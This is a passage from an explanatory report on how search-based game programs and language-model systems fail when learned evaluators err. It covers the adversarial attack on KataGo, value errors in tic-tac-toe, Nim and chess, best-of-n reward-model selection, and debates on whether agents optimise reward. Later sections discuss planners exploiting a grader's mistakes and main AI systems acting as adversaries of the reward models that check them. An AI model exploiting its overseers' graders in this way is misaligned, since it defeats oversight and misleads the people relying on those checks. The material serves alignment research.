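Lan and colleagues found evidence that the move history matters. When they averaged the network's policy over two different orders of the same recent moves, the one-stone attack's success rate against the network alone fell from 84% to 58%, and the two-stone attack's fell from 100% to 89%. The stones on the board determine nearly everything about the right move in these positions, so the network should not depend so heavily on which stone came last, even though the objection is right that nobody could use this attack in an ordinary game.

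Three amateur players agreed after a short look that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of a sample. They could also identify every bad move the network made alone, but only 70% of the bad moves made after a search, because search removes the crudest errors first.

### Small games with known answers

In Go, researchers have to use a stronger search to approximate a position's true value, but in smaller games a solver can compute that value exactly. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe and checked its value network on every legal position.

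With search, the program soon played optimally against a perfect opponent, but its value network was still badly wrong for some positions. On about 4% of legal positions, the squared error was above 3. This is an error of more than 1.7 on a scale from −1 to +1, so the network was confidently predicting a loss in a won position, or the reverse. The errors were largest in positions the program had rarely or never visited in training.

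The policy network often gave the right move in positions where the value network's evaluation was wrong. In some, it chose the winning move while the value network predicted defeat. AlphaZero's loss function does not require the two outputs to agree.

For larger games, Grupen and colleagues made the trained program play the move it considered worst on each turn, which took it to positions it would normally avoid. After 100,000 games they had collected 10,241 endgame positions with large value errors in 4×4 tic-tac-toe (average squared error 2.63) and 52,768 in Connect Four (2.36). They conclude that search "masks" these errors. An opponent has few chances to reach these positions from the normal start, and near the end of a game a short search can find the true result.

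They reduced the errors by changing the training. On some turns the program chose its move from the value network alone, so that errors in the value affected play. They also added rotated or mirrored copies of positions, choosing the copy whose value differed most from the original's. Together, the changes cut the average squared error on the collected positions to 1.20 in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 1.29 in Connect Four.

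Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, applied a stricter test by comparing every move with a solver's. All 60 Connect Four self-play games contained mistakes. The program's moves matched the solver's 79% of the time in those games, but in only 33 of 56 positions (59%) reached by random play. The solver ranks faster wins higher, so some moves counted as mistakes may still win. Others are real errors, because in an example game the result under perfect play changed back and forth between a win, a draw and a loss.

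### Nim and the limits of pattern recognition

In Nim, players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The game is impartial, meaning that both players always have the same moves available. A simple rule identifies every lost position. If each heap is written as a sum of different powers of two, the player to move is lost exactly when every power appears an even number of times across all the heaps.

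For example, heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 become 1, 2+1, 4+1, 4+1 and 8+1. There is one 8, two 4s, one 2 and five 1s, so the player to move can win. The only winning move reduces the heap of nine counters to two, which gives two 4s, two 2s and four 1s.

In Nim, adding one counter to one heap can reverse the result, however large the rest of the position is. In Go, a network that sees most of the board can usually estimate who is ahead. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. Its value network predicted the winner in about 90% of positions with five heaps and just over 60% with six, and was close to chance with seven. The program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions still rose, most clearly with five heaps.

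Zhou and Riis also ran very long searches on single positions. They report the winning move's share of the visits, and the table shows approximate counts calculated from those shares. The five-heap position is the example above, and the six-heap position has heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10.

| Total simulations | Visits to the winning move, five heaps | Visits to the winning move, six heaps |
|---|---|---|
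| 64 | 1 | 3 |
| 256 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 3 |
| 65,536 | 1 | 35,000 |
| 4,194,304 | 9 | 4.2 million |

Search corrects the network after a long delay in the six-heap position, but never does in the five-heap position. There, the network gave 97.4% of its prior to a losing move, and the winning move's share fell from 1.56% to 0.0002%. Zhou and Riis describe this as the search reinforcing the wrong prior. But the number of visits to the winning move never fell, and the program was already wrong at 64 simulations, so the error persisted rather than grew. The value network rated the leading alternatives as nearly lost, so PUCT would have quickly revisited the winning move if it had looked any better. The first visit to that move therefore probably returned a very low value.

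The failure is remarkable because the five-heap game has only 3,840 positions. A program that worked backwards from the empty board could solve all of them with far less computation than those four million simulations.

With seven heaps, the network gave all the opening moves similar priors and values near zero. After four million simulations, none of the three winning moves had more than about 1% of the visits.

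Two control experiments suggest that the arithmetic is a large part of the difficulty. Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a table that stored a separate entry for each position, and on five heaps the table's policy was about twice as accurate as the network's. The table's values were about as accurate as the network's, so this experiment supports their explanation more for the policy than for the value. They also changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, which makes taking one counter at a time the best strategy. The network learned this strategy within ten rounds of training.

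Chomp, another impartial game, provides some evidence that the training signal is also at fault. Players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below and to its right, and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. Kong and colleagues found that ordinary AlphaZero made mistakes in all 60 games on a 9×10 board and all 60 on a 10×11 board. They then added a solver's best moves to the policy's training labels, without changing the search. AlphaZero now played perfectly in 34 of 60 games on the 9×10 board and all 60 on the 10×11 board. So the network could learn most of the right moves, at least in the positions that come up in its own games, but it had not learned them from self-play alone.

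### Chess programs with and without search

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, has errors in both its policy and its value estimates. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied its policy network without search and found 8,648 chess puzzles in which the middle layers selected the correct move but the final output did not. Most of the correct moves were sacrifices, checks or captures, and the network usually replaced them with quieter moves.

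In 97% of these puzzles, Leela's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move its policy chose. This is the reverse of the mismatch in tic-tac-toe, where the policy was right and the value wrong. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's internal numbers away from features associated with safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They also report that the policy's training target, which comes from the visit counts of a search, would put almost all its weight on the solution. Search therefore corrects these errors, but training on search results hasn't removed them from the policy.

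Some value errors may also persist because self-play avoids the positions where they occur. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a chess position that the network evaluates as about even, at 0.004, while a search evaluates it at −0.82. Ordinary self-play search detects the problem and avoids the position, so it never enters the training data and the network never learns its true value. The paper proposes a modified search designed to reach positions that the program evaluates wrongly.

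*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a way to detect evaluation errors without knowing a position's true value. Rotating the board doesn't change the value of a chess position with no pawns and no castling, and a position with only one legal move has the same value before and after that move. If Leela gives very different values to two positions that should be equal, at least one of those values must be wrong.

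Such failures were rare at 400 search nodes per evaluation. Rotating or reflecting the board changed the value by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of 200,000 positions without pawns. The consequences could still be serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but its estimate dropped to 0% after that move.

Search reduced these errors slowly. With eight times as many nodes, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the check and the size of the discrepancy. Even at 1,600 nodes, an algorithm that looked for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. As with KataGo, an average error rate is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can find.

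A few errors persist even in much longer searches. Zhou and Riis show a position from a game against Stockfish in which White can force checkmate in five moves. Leela's policy gave the first of these moves a prior of 16.5%, making it the second choice, but the program had not found the mate after searching more than a million nodes. Traditional alpha-beta search would typically find it almost immediately. This is the strongest chess example in this report of an error that persists. Since the first move's prior was not unusual, the trouble must lie later in the line.

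None of these chess results shows a longer search replacing a good move with a bad one. Most of the tests could not have detected this, because they either used the network alone or started from positions the program already misjudged.

### When a proof checker has the final say

AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, uses an AlphaZero-style search to prove mathematical theorems. A position is a partly finished proof in the programming language Lean, and a move is a proof step. A network suggests steps and estimates how much of the proof remains. In 2024 the system solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

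When a line of search ends, Lean checks every step by fixed rules, so the search can't return a false proof, however high the network's estimate. If the network overrates a hopeless approach, the error may persist while the search spends days on that approach and misses an easy proof elsewhere. But more search can't turn a correct answer into an incorrect one.

The guarantee covers only the statement written in Lean. If someone mistranslates the original problem, AlphaProof may find a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

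### Language models that choose with a learned scorer

Many language-model systems have no such checker. They generate several answers to a question, score them with a second network, and return the one with the highest score. The second network resembles a value network, but there is no final game result to correct its scores.

A system that samples n answers from a model and returns the one with the highest score can fail even if the scorer is rarely wrong. Suppose that 20% of the model's answers are correct and score 0.9, one in a thousand is wrong but scores 0.99, and the rest are wrong and get low scores. The system is right only if it samples at least one correct answer and no wrong answer that scores 0.99, which has a probability of 0.999^n − 0.799^n. With an exact checker, the probability would be 1 − 0.8^n.

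| Answers generated | Right with the learned scorer | Right with an exact checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 88% | 89% |
| 30 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 37% | Nearly 100% |

Beyond about 30 answers, more search makes the result worse, even though the scorer is wrong about only one answer in a thousand. This amplification follows from the optimizer's curse.

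Cobbe and colleagues observed such a reversal in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Their language model generated several answers to each school-level mathematics question, and a trained verifier picked the one it rated highest. Accuracy rose with the number of answers up to about 400 per question, then began to fall. They suggest that larger samples are more likely to contain a wrong answer that the verifier rates highly.

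A learned scorer can also mislead a search before any answer is complete. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested systems that score partial solutions and continue only the most promising ones. With few samples, this method beat generating complete solutions independently. As the number of samples grew, the advantage shrank and then reversed, because the scorers sometimes discarded every partial solution that could have led to a correct answer. The problem was worse on hard questions and on questions unlike the scorer's training data.

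When a guided search falls behind independent sampling, that is weaker evidence of amplification than Cobbe and colleagues' result, because the search may still be improving, just more slowly. The cause resembles what happens in Nim, where PUCT nearly abandons the winning move after a bad first estimate. PUCT can return to a neglected move later, but a search that has deleted a partial solution can't recover it.

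## Does such an agent pursue its reward or its own estimate of it?

AlphaZero, KataGo and MuZero all mix written and learned parts, but in different proportions:

| | AlphaZero | KataGo | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules inside the search | Written | Written | Learned, except for the legal moves at the root |
| Terminal reward | Written | Written, plus a score term centred on a learned forecast | Written, but the search never uses it |
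| Value estimate | Learned | Learned forecasts of result and score, joined by a written formula | Learned |
| Search procedure | Written | Written | Written |
| Value of a finished game in the tree | True result | True result and score | The network's estimate |
| Training target for the value | Result of the game | Result, score and owner of each point | Result of the game; in Atari, ten real rewards plus an estimate |

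The written reward can affect a move if the search reaches a finished game and uses its result, or if earlier training fitted the value estimate to the results of past games. The policy prior also carries some information about the reward indirectly, because it learns from past searches.

A short formula combines the two routes. Suppose a share f of the passes below a move ended in finished games with an average result of z, and the rest ended in unfinished positions with an average estimate of v. The move's average is then

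Q = f · z + (1 − f) · v

The share of the search's evaluations that come from finished games, f, is practically zero in the opening. Suppose the network rates a lost position at +0.98, while every finished game below it is worth −1. If another move averages +0.90, the search will rate that move higher once f exceeds about 4%. If the best alternative averages 0, f has to exceed about 49%. In MuZero, f is always zero because the network scores even finished games.

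### Turner and Branwen on AlphaZero

Alex Turner works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. He has argued since 2022 that a trained agent need not aim at its reward. His clearest case is a program that doesn't search. In REINFORCE, a learning algorithm from 1992, each weight w of a policy network π changes after an action a in state s by

Δw = α(r − b) · ∂ log π(a | s) / ∂w

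Here r is the reward, b is a baseline and α is the learning rate. With α at 0.01 and b at 0.2, a win (r = 1) multiplies the gradient by 0.008, which makes the chosen moves more likely, and a loss (r = −1) multiplies it by −0.012, which makes them less likely. After training, the program picks moves by running the network and does not have to compute or predict r.

Turner later said he should have limited his original post to algorithms of this kind. He agrees that a tree search with true rewards at its leaves does optimise the reward. AlphaZero is harder to classify because the leaves of its search mostly hold estimates.

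Turner and Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued about AlphaZero in the comments on Turner's essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (x-risk means existential risk). Branwen complained that Turner treats programs like AlphaZero as a minor exception, even though very capable AI systems would presumably plan. Turner replied that his claim covers AlphaZero too. In his view, training a leaf evaluator on a reward and then improving it by searching over its own estimates doesn't make the whole system optimise that reward. The system might instead pursue something that accompanied reward in training, such as capturing pieces. Turner would accept Branwen's description if most of the optimisation came from searching over the reward itself.

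Branwen's answer relies on convergence. If the search tree grew far enough, every line would end in a finished game scored by the rules, and the network's errors would no longer affect the result. He regards the network as a cache, a store of answers that saves the search from working them out again, and adding a cache to a function doesn't change what the function computes. The network's estimates also come from the reward, and training keeps correcting them.

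He adds some evidence from playing style. Go programs that used MCTS gave up territory when they were ahead, to make the win safer, and took big risks when behind. A program that had come to value territory for its own sake would not do this.

### Testing the two positions

In another comment on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner says he would call a planning agent "reward-driven" if most of its optimisation came from optimising reward directly rather than from the leaf evaluation. He adds that AlphaZero was still extremely good without its tree search.

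Search can add a great deal of strength even when the reward itself contributes little directly. AlphaGo Zero's raw network was 2,130 Elo points weaker than the full program, which corresponds to winning about one game in 200,000 against it. Few search simulations reach a finished game before the endgame, so most of the gain from search came from combining the network's own estimates of later positions.

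MuZero's search never uses a true game result, yet MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Using true results in the search therefore seems to add little strength in ordinary games, at least when the network has learned to recognise finished positions. This supports Turner, although the two programs also differ in other ways.

The playing styles Branwen cites are good evidence of what the estimates forecast. Older MCTS programs played rollouts to the end of the game, so every evaluation included a true result. AlphaZero's estimates forecast the game's result because that was the training label, and KataGo keeps more of its points because Wu added points to the utility. The written reward thus determines what the network learns to predict, and the network predicts it well in ordinary positions. The games offer little support for Turner's idea that such a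 program might pursue captured pieces. He also lists winning itself as a possible substitute for the reward, but the two are hard to separate in AlphaZero because the reward records who won.

The convergence argument is weaker. It describes a limit that MuZero's search doesn't have. KataGo's search does have it, but at ten million visits per move KataGo still lost most of its games to the cyclic adversary. Between 4,096 visits and ten million, each sixteenfold increase in search lowered the adversary's rating by about 160 Elo points. If that trend continued, cutting the adversary's win rate to 1% would take roughly 10^14 visits per move, or more than a thousand years of computing per move on the same hardware. The trend might well break, because evaluations change suddenly once a search finds the capture. But no feasible search is close to the limit that Branwen describes. A very long search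 was not enough even in five-heap Nim, which is a much smaller game.

A value network also differs from an ordinary cache, which holds answers a program has already computed and leaves the program to compute any that are missing. The network returns a number for every position, however unlike its training data, and AlphaZero's search gives an unreliable estimate the same weight as a reliable one. These numbers are also forecasts of the program's own results, which can differ from the minimax values that an unlimited search would find.

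Errors did shrink, though, as Branwen would expect. Longer searches saved KataGo in most of the lost-ring positions that Wang and colleagues tested, and training on rings corrected many of its evaluations. But Wu had to supply the training positions by hand, because years of self-play had not reached them. Training on the exact reward was effective as soon as games reached those positions.

Turner and Branwen disagree partly because they are looking at different time scales. During a single search the value network stays fixed, and the program favours positions with high estimates, including lost positions whose estimates are too high. Over many games, training moves the estimates towards the actual results. So Turner's description fits how AlphaZero picks a move mid-game, while Branwen's fits the direction in which training and longer searches push it. Near the end of a game, the search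 often uses the reward itself.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, separates two ways of getting a good answer. A direct optimiser works on each new situation as it arises. In a state s, with an objective U, it computes

a* = argmax_a U(s, a)

by comparing possible actions a. An amortised optimiser does most of its work in advance. It fits a function f with parameters φ to a set of examples x_i and good answers y_i,

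φ* = argmin_φ Σ_i L(f_φ(x_i), y_i)

where L measures the error, and then answers a new case by computing f_φ*(s) once. The name comes from accounting, because the cost of training is spread over all later uses.

With unlimited computation, the direct optimiser finds the best action, while the amortised one finds only the best fit to its examples. Millidge illustrates the difference with chess, where a tree search needs only the rules and an enormous amount of computation, but a network that plays without search must be trained on millions of games.

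AlphaZero uses both direct and amortised optimisation. Its search is direct, its policy network is amortised, and training fits the policy to the search results. Commenting on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Millidge said that agents like AlphaGo contain a component that directly maximises reward, guided by learned heuristics. Turner agreed that AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible course of action, would maximise reward, but objected that this would be a bad way to spend computation and that direct optimisation had not worked at scale. AlphaProof is at least a partial counterexample, since it searches for days and accepts only proofs that pass an exact check, though a network also guides its search.

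Millidge's distinction concerns when the optimisation happens. Whether the objective is written or learned is a separate matter, so the two can combine in four ways:

| | Written objective | Learned objective |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: search at the time of the decision | A solver that works through every position in Nim | AlphaZero in the opening; a language-model system that picks the highest-scoring of many answers |
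| Amortised: a trained response without search | A policy network trained with REINFORCE on game results | A language model trained to score well with a learned reward model |

AlphaZero's search belongs in the top left of the table, as a direct reward maximiser, only when most of its simulations reach the end of the game. Otherwise, it directly optimises the value network's estimate, which is itself amortised.

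Millidge expects direct and amortised optimisers to differ in safety. A direct optimiser with enough computation can act in ways unlike anything it has done before. An amortised optimiser should mostly stay close to its training examples, and its main risk is generalising badly to new cases. One objection is that an amortised agent trained on enough varied experience would also learn unwanted solutions if it had found them while exploring.

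Go offers some evidence against simply ranking direct search as less safe than amortised play. Without search, KataGo is purely amortised, choosing moves straight from its trained network, and the cyclic adversary beat it in every game. The network generalises badly to ring-shaped groups, and adding search made KataGo harder to beat. Search was safer because it applied the exact rules of Go and could sometimes reach the capture. It lacks this advantage when it relies on a learned scorer and has no true results to reach.

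### Does the policy guard against the value network?

A forum user raised a related question about the original AlphaGo, which was much stronger with its policy network than without it. On the user's reading, the value network and rollouts make AlphaGo a consequentialist utility maximiser, meaning an agent that picks the action it predicts will have the best consequences. The policy network, on this reading, only recognises which moves are normal in a given position. The user asked why a pattern-matcher would help if judging consequences is the right way to choose.

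The most mundane explanation is the amount of computation required. Near the start of a game, evaluating every legal move with the value network would take about 361 runs, while the policy network rates all the moves in one. In one position shown in the AlphaGo paper, the policy network gave the move AlphaGo played a prior of about 35%, roughly 126 times its share under a uniform distribution. That ratio overstates the network's contribution, because the version without it used move probabilities that took less computation to produce, rather than a uniform distribution.

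A move that doesn't look good may also be worth searching. Some kinds of sacrifice usually fail but win the game when they work, so a search should check them even if their average value is poor.

The user's preferred explanation was that the policy protects the search from flaws in the value network. Suppose a position is lost, but the value network overrates it. Moves that keep the weakness hidden will then get higher ratings than moves that expose it but improve the player's real chances. A policy trained on expert games may give the concealing moves a low prior, so the search will mostly avoid exploring them.

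The AlphaGo comparison can't separate this effect from the reduction in computation, but later experiments suggest that it occurs in some settings. When He and colleagues tested MuZero, the policy prior seemed to keep the search away from actions for which the learned model made poor predictions. This is the same kind of protection, although the errors were in the model rather than in a value network.

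The policy and the value estimate can compensate for each other's mistakes only when they have different weaknesses. Leela's value estimates were usually right in the chess puzzles where its policy was wrong, and in tic-tac-toe AlphaZero's policy was often right where its value estimate was wrong. In the cyclic attack, both of KataGo's outputs fail together, because its value network rates the ring of stones as safe and its policy seldom suggests the moves that would save it. Both outputs come from the same network and are trained on the same games, which makes shared mistakes likely.

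Because the prior also affects their visit counts, AlphaGo's successors are not pure maximisers, though they come closer to it in longer searches.

### Planners that search for an evaluator's errors

Turner and Garrett Baker made a more general argument in 2022 about agents that choose plans by maximising an evaluator's output. They call the part that proposes plans the actor and the part that scores them the grader. The actor picks

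p* = argmax_p G(p), where G(p) = V(p) + e(p)

V(p) is how good plan p really is, and e(p) is the grader's error. If the search covers enough plans, it will include some with very large positive errors, and maximising the grader's score, G, selects those. A designer who wanted diamonds would get plans that score highly on the diamond test, whether or not they produce any diamonds.

Turner and Baker compare two children. One cares about working hard, and the other only about what his mother would judge to be hard work. The two behave alike when young. As the second child gets cleverer, he notices oddities in her judgement and learns to exploit them. He starts to plan around even slight misjudgements, such as her rating him more highly when he spends time near a teacher she likes.

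Turner and Baker's argument applies even if the grader is a function inside the agent that scores imagined plans, with no real device to tamper with or real person to deceive. It is about agents whose whole aim is a high score, so it doesn't cover someone who compares five ideas for an afternoon and picks the most enjoyable one, even though that person is using a grader.

Long plans make the problem worse because there are so many of them. With 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 plans. If the grader scores one plan in a trillion far too highly, there are 100 million such plans. An agent that examined 1,000 plans at random would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding any of them, while an exhaustive search would find them all.

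One reply is therefore that real agents search only a little. Turner and Baker partly agree. A person choosing among three research projects may pass over the best one because they considered it in a bad mood, but the mistake is unlikely to be a disaster. They also argue that a sensible agent would avoid lines of thought likely to mislead its judgement, since being misled doesn't get it what it wants.

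Critics doubt that this is enough. People adopt destructive ideologies after considering relatively few ideas, and a very capable AI system would presumably consider far more than one person does. Turner answers that in most of those cases someone else was trying to persuade the victim. A guided search is also more dangerous than a random sample of the same size, because it keeps returning to whatever scores well. For example, a tree search that examines 1,000 positions will spend many of its visits on positions that follow an overrated move.

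Another reply is to keep the agent close to a prior P, a distribution over ordinary plans. Instead of the single best plan, it chooses a distribution π that maximises

Σ_p π(p)G(p) − λ · KL(π, P)

where KL measures the distance from the prior. The solution is π(p) ∝ P(p) · exp(G(p)/λ). Suppose ordinary plans score 1, and the fooling plans score 10 but have a total prior probability of one in a trillion. With λ at 1, the agent picks a fooling plan about eight times in a billion. With λ at 0.25, it picks one more than 99.9% of the time. The penalty protects very well up to a point and then hardly at all, and a designer who doesn't know how large the grader's errors are can't tell where that point lies.

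Quantilisation avoids this sudden change. The agent samples at random from, say, the best-scoring 1% of the prior, so no class of plans can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the prior. The probability of choosing a fooling plan would rise from one in a trillion to at most one in ten billion. Turner and Baker ask where the prior and the cut-off would come from. If the prior is uniform over all sequences of actions, there may be no cut-off at which most of the selected plans produce real diamonds. A stricter cut-off gives better scores but less protection.

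The agent could also trust high estimates less when they are unreliable, as Smith and Winkler recommend. Turner and Baker respond that this assumes the prior and the estimated error sizes are right. A wide enough search will find plans for which those are wrong too. KataGo's uncertainty weighting has the same limitation, since it does little against mistakes the network is confident about.

Some commenters suggested replacing the strict maximum with a softer rule, in which the probability of choosing an option rises smoothly with its estimated value. This helps when the estimates are close, but if one option's estimate is ten temperature units above the other's, the softer rule still picks it more than 99.99% of the time.

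Using several graders and favouring plans on which they agree would help if the graders made different mistakes. Turner objects that the actor would still be working against each grader. Graders can also share mistakes. In Go, Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo all misjudged rings as KataGo did, so a panel of the four networks would have agreed on the wrong answer.

Turner proposes training agents that want the diamonds themselves, and using evaluations only to teach them. Critics reply that the problem returns in another form. If such an agent finds a more efficient way to make diamonds that leaves some impurities, it has to decide whether the product still counts as diamond, and its search for efficiency will tend to favour products that its concept wrongly accepts. Turner's side answers that the agent has a reason to keep its concept accurate, since it wants real diamonds. The two sides did not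 settle this. However, a commenter who defended Turner's view accepted that an agent does optimise its value function if it runs a Monte Carlo tree search and picks the action that function rates highest, which is close to how AlphaZero works.

### An outside opponent and an inside planner

The attacks on KataGo, often cited in this debate, differ from the case Turner and Baker describe. In their argument, an agent's own planner finds the errors in its evaluator, whereas an outside opponent found KataGo's. That adversary trained on the real results of its games, and its reward was as exact as KataGo's. KataGo's search missed the danger when the adversary built a ring, but it did not steer play toward rings that its evaluator overrated. Longer searches either improved its choices or left them wrong.

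Two features of Go probably make internal exploitation less of a problem. First, the opponent moves every other turn, whereas a planner acting alone chooses every step. KataGo's search assumes that the opponent will choose whatever the same network rates as worst for KataGo, so it can plan a path to an overrated position only if the opponent's best replies also lead there.

Second, AlphaZero trains on the games its search produces. If the search overrates a type of position and steers towards it, self-play games will reach such positions and some will be lost, which lowers the estimate. This tends to correct the error, provided that the program playing the other side can exploit it. A language-model system that picks the highest-scoring answer from thousands usually has a fixed scorer, so the scorer's errors persist from one question to the next. This may be why amplification is so much easier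 to demonstrate in those systems.

Go better supports a related claim, that an evaluator can be far more skilled than the system exploiting it and still lose. Turner and Baker argue that a planner optimising against a particular grader needs information only about that grader's mistakes. They therefore reject the idea of keeping a planner in check with a stronger grader, which relies on judging plans being easier than making them. The cyclic adversary fits their description. It loses to amateurs and judges nearly all positions worse than KataGo does, but it kept beating KataGo.

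*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, applies this result to AI alignment. Many alignment proposals use a helper system, such as a learned reward model, to train or check a main system. The essay treats the main system as a potential adversary of the helper and rates the danger by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. It rates the danger as high for training against a learned reward model, because the main system learns to increase the helper's output. It rates the danger as low to medium for imitating human examples, because the main system gains little by exploiting a helper.

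The essay gives two reasons for expecting Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit: their whole purpose is to resist an opponent, and search is optimal in the limit. The attack worked anyway, which is a reason to expect weaknesses in systems with neither advantage, but it doesn't show how often a main system would find them. The adversary had a fixed victim, unlimited practice games and direct access to the victim's network, and a main system may have much less. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* makes a similar point about tools used only for a final check, which give the main system no training signal or chance to practise.

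### Changing the written reward

When only part of an agent's objective is written exactly, that part guarantees less about its behaviour than it may seem to. A programmer can prove that the scoring code for Go is correct, and KataGo's scoring code was not at fault when it lost its ring-shaped groups. The code did not affect those decisions because the search did not reach the positions where it applied. Predicting such an agent's behaviour therefore requires testing its estimates in the situations where they determine its choices, including situations that a hostile opponent might create.

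The learned network also keeps its old estimates when the written reward changes. Suppose a programmer wants AlphaZero to lose on purpose to beginners and reverses the reward, so that a win counts as −1 and a loss as +1, but leaves the network as it was. If the network rates a move at +0.8, and 5% of the search passes below that move end in finished games, all of them wins, the move's average is now 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.71. The equivalent losing move averages −0.71. The program would still play to win, and would prefer the losing move only where finished games made up more than 44% of the passes. It would probably play well for most of the game and then start playing to lose near the end. After the same change, MuZero would not alter its play at all until it had trained on new results.

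In this example the programmer could also reverse the sign of the network's estimates, but most changes to the reward can't be handled so easily. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues, 2022) discusses whether to reward a program for winning or for points. A network trained only on wins outputs only the chance of winning, and a position with a 90% chance might have an expected lead of 2 points or of 40. To switch to points, the program would have to play new games and learn a new estimate from them.

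KataGo is easier to redirect because its network forecasts the result and the score separately, and a written formula combines them. In the earlier example, with the score weight c at 0.4, KataGo rated a move with a 96% chance of winning and a 14-point lead above one with a 98% chance and a 6-point lead. If a user set c below about 0.15, the search would switch to the safer move without retraining. The forecasts would be slightly out of date, because they would still describe games that KataGo played with the old weight. If the new aim depended on something the network doesn't forecast, such as how long the game lasts, KataGo would need a new output and new games to train it.
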